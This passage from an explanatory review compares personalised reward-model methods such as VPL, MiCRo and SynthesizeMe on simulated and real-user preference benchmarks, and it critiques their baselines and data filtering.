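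These users are also much simpler than people, since there are only two or four types and each is perfectly consistent. VPL uses a handful of answers to identify the rule a user follows, which is easier than learning a real person's tastes.

### Stated preferences and the choice of baseline

Shen and colleagues' tests of MiCRo raise a related problem. Each comparison in their main dataset, RPR, comes with a written criterion, such as clarity or humour. MiCRo uses the criterion to weight its heads, but the single-score model can't adapt to it. The table shows average accuracy on RPR after training on three datasets.

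| Training data | Single head | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|
| RPR | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| Preference-700K | 80.0% | 81.1% |

MiCRo leads a single head trained on RPR by 16 points, but it leads one trained on Preference-700K, a large general dataset, by only 1, even though that head didn't know what the user had asked for. A likely reason is that many of RPR's labels contradict each other for a model that can't see the criteria. One comparison may favour a playful answer and the next a rigorous one.

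MiCRo was 78.3 percent accurate on HelpSteer2's own attributes, compared with 76.3 percent for a single head. ArmoRM, which was trained on more than 500,000 attribute labels, scored 71.1 percent on HelpSteer2 and 84.0 percent on RPR, so more detailed supervision helped on RPR but not on HelpSteer2.

### A retest on simulated users

Kim and Kim repeated the Pets and UltraFeedback-P tests in 2026 with newer language models. They also tested Swap-guided Preference Learning, their modified version of VPL.

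| Model | Pets, 3B | Pets, 8B | Two types, 3B | Two types, 8B | Four types, 3B | Four types, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 57.5% | 60.7% | 62.3% | 62.6% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| Distributional | 62.0% | 61.0% | 62.2% | 62.7% | 57.0% | 57.7% |
| VPL | 99.7% | 75.3% | 62.4% | 62.7% | 57.0% | 57.1% |
| Swap-guided | 100% | 100% | 63.3% | 63.7% | 61.6% | 62.2% |

VPL's 25-point lead with two types of user disappeared, and with four types VPL showed the posterior collapse described earlier. The swap-guided version still led by about 1 point with two types and almost 5 points with four.

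The pooled models also did much better than in the original two-user test. An accuracy of 62 percent is impossible if two equally common types disagree about every pair. By the formula above, the types would have to agree on at least a quarter of the pairs, unless one type was more common or the pairs contained clues about the type. Such clues are plausible because Kim and Kim chose the responses for each pair according to one type's scores.

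The two papers' scores on UltraFeedback-P aren't directly comparable, but the retest shows that VPL's original advantage was fragile. Its accuracy on Pets fell from 99.7 to 75.3 percent when a larger language model replaced a smaller one, even though Pets has only one prompt and four animals.

### Real users

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from the choices of 131 people from Chatbot Arena and 723 from PRISM. Chatbot Arena users compared answers to their own questions, while PRISM recruited people from around the world and emphasised values and controversial topics. The researchers filtered the data in three steps:

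1. They kept only users with at least five comparisons.
2. GPT-4o-mini rated how much the best answer to each question might depend on the user, and the researchers used these ratings to select questions.
3. They kept pairs on which five language model judges strongly disagreed.

The last two steps should favour personalised models, because they remove questions everyone is likely to agree on. Half of the users were set aside for testing, and the personalised models had access to some of each test user's other choices.

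| Model | Chatbot Arena, 3B | Chatbot Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judge | 54.2% | 53.7% | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| VPL | 56.7% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 60.6% | 56.7% | 56.8% | 54.2% |
| Bradley-Terry | 69.0% | 68.3% | 61.7% | 64.3% |

The 95 percent margins of error are about 4 to 6 points for Chatbot Arena and 1 to 2 points for PRISM. VPL did better than guessing on PRISM, but we can't be confident that it did on Chatbot Arena with the larger model. The Bradley-Terry model, which gave every user the same ranking, was the most accurate in all four columns.

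Its success also suggests that the third filter didn't work quite as intended, since people evidently agree on some pairs that divide language model judges. If people had been evenly split over most of the remaining pairs, no pooled model could have scored much above 50 percent.

However, the comparison is unfair to VPL and PAL because Ryan and colleagues trained the Bradley-Terry model on unfiltered data, with about 23,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and 44,000 from PRISM. The whole filtered benchmark has only 1,338 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and 16,705 from PRISM, and just 23 of its Chatbot Arena users were in the training group. VPL may have done badly because it had too few people to learn from, rather than because of its design.

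The difference in data still reflects an advantage of pooled models, which can learn from people who answer only one question. VPL needs several answers from each person, and most Chatbot Arena users gave too few to pass the first filter.

In SynthesizeMe, a method proposed by Ryan and colleagues, a language model writes a short description of a user based on their earlier choices. The reward model takes this description as input along with the prompt and response. It trains on the unfiltered data, with descriptions for users who gave enough answers. Adding the descriptions changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.7 points relative to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model across three model sizes, well within the margins of error.

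Descriptions alone therefore added little once the reward model had plenty of general data. Knowing users' demographics didn't help much either. A language model judge that received them predicted PRISM users' preferences correctly 54 to 55 percent of the time.

A longer record of someone's choices might be more useful. When the researchers gave a 70-billion-parameter judge between 2 and 15 of a Chatbot Arena user's earlier comparisons, its accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each additional comparison. Most users in the benchmark had fewer than 25 comparisons, too few to tell how far that improvement would continue.
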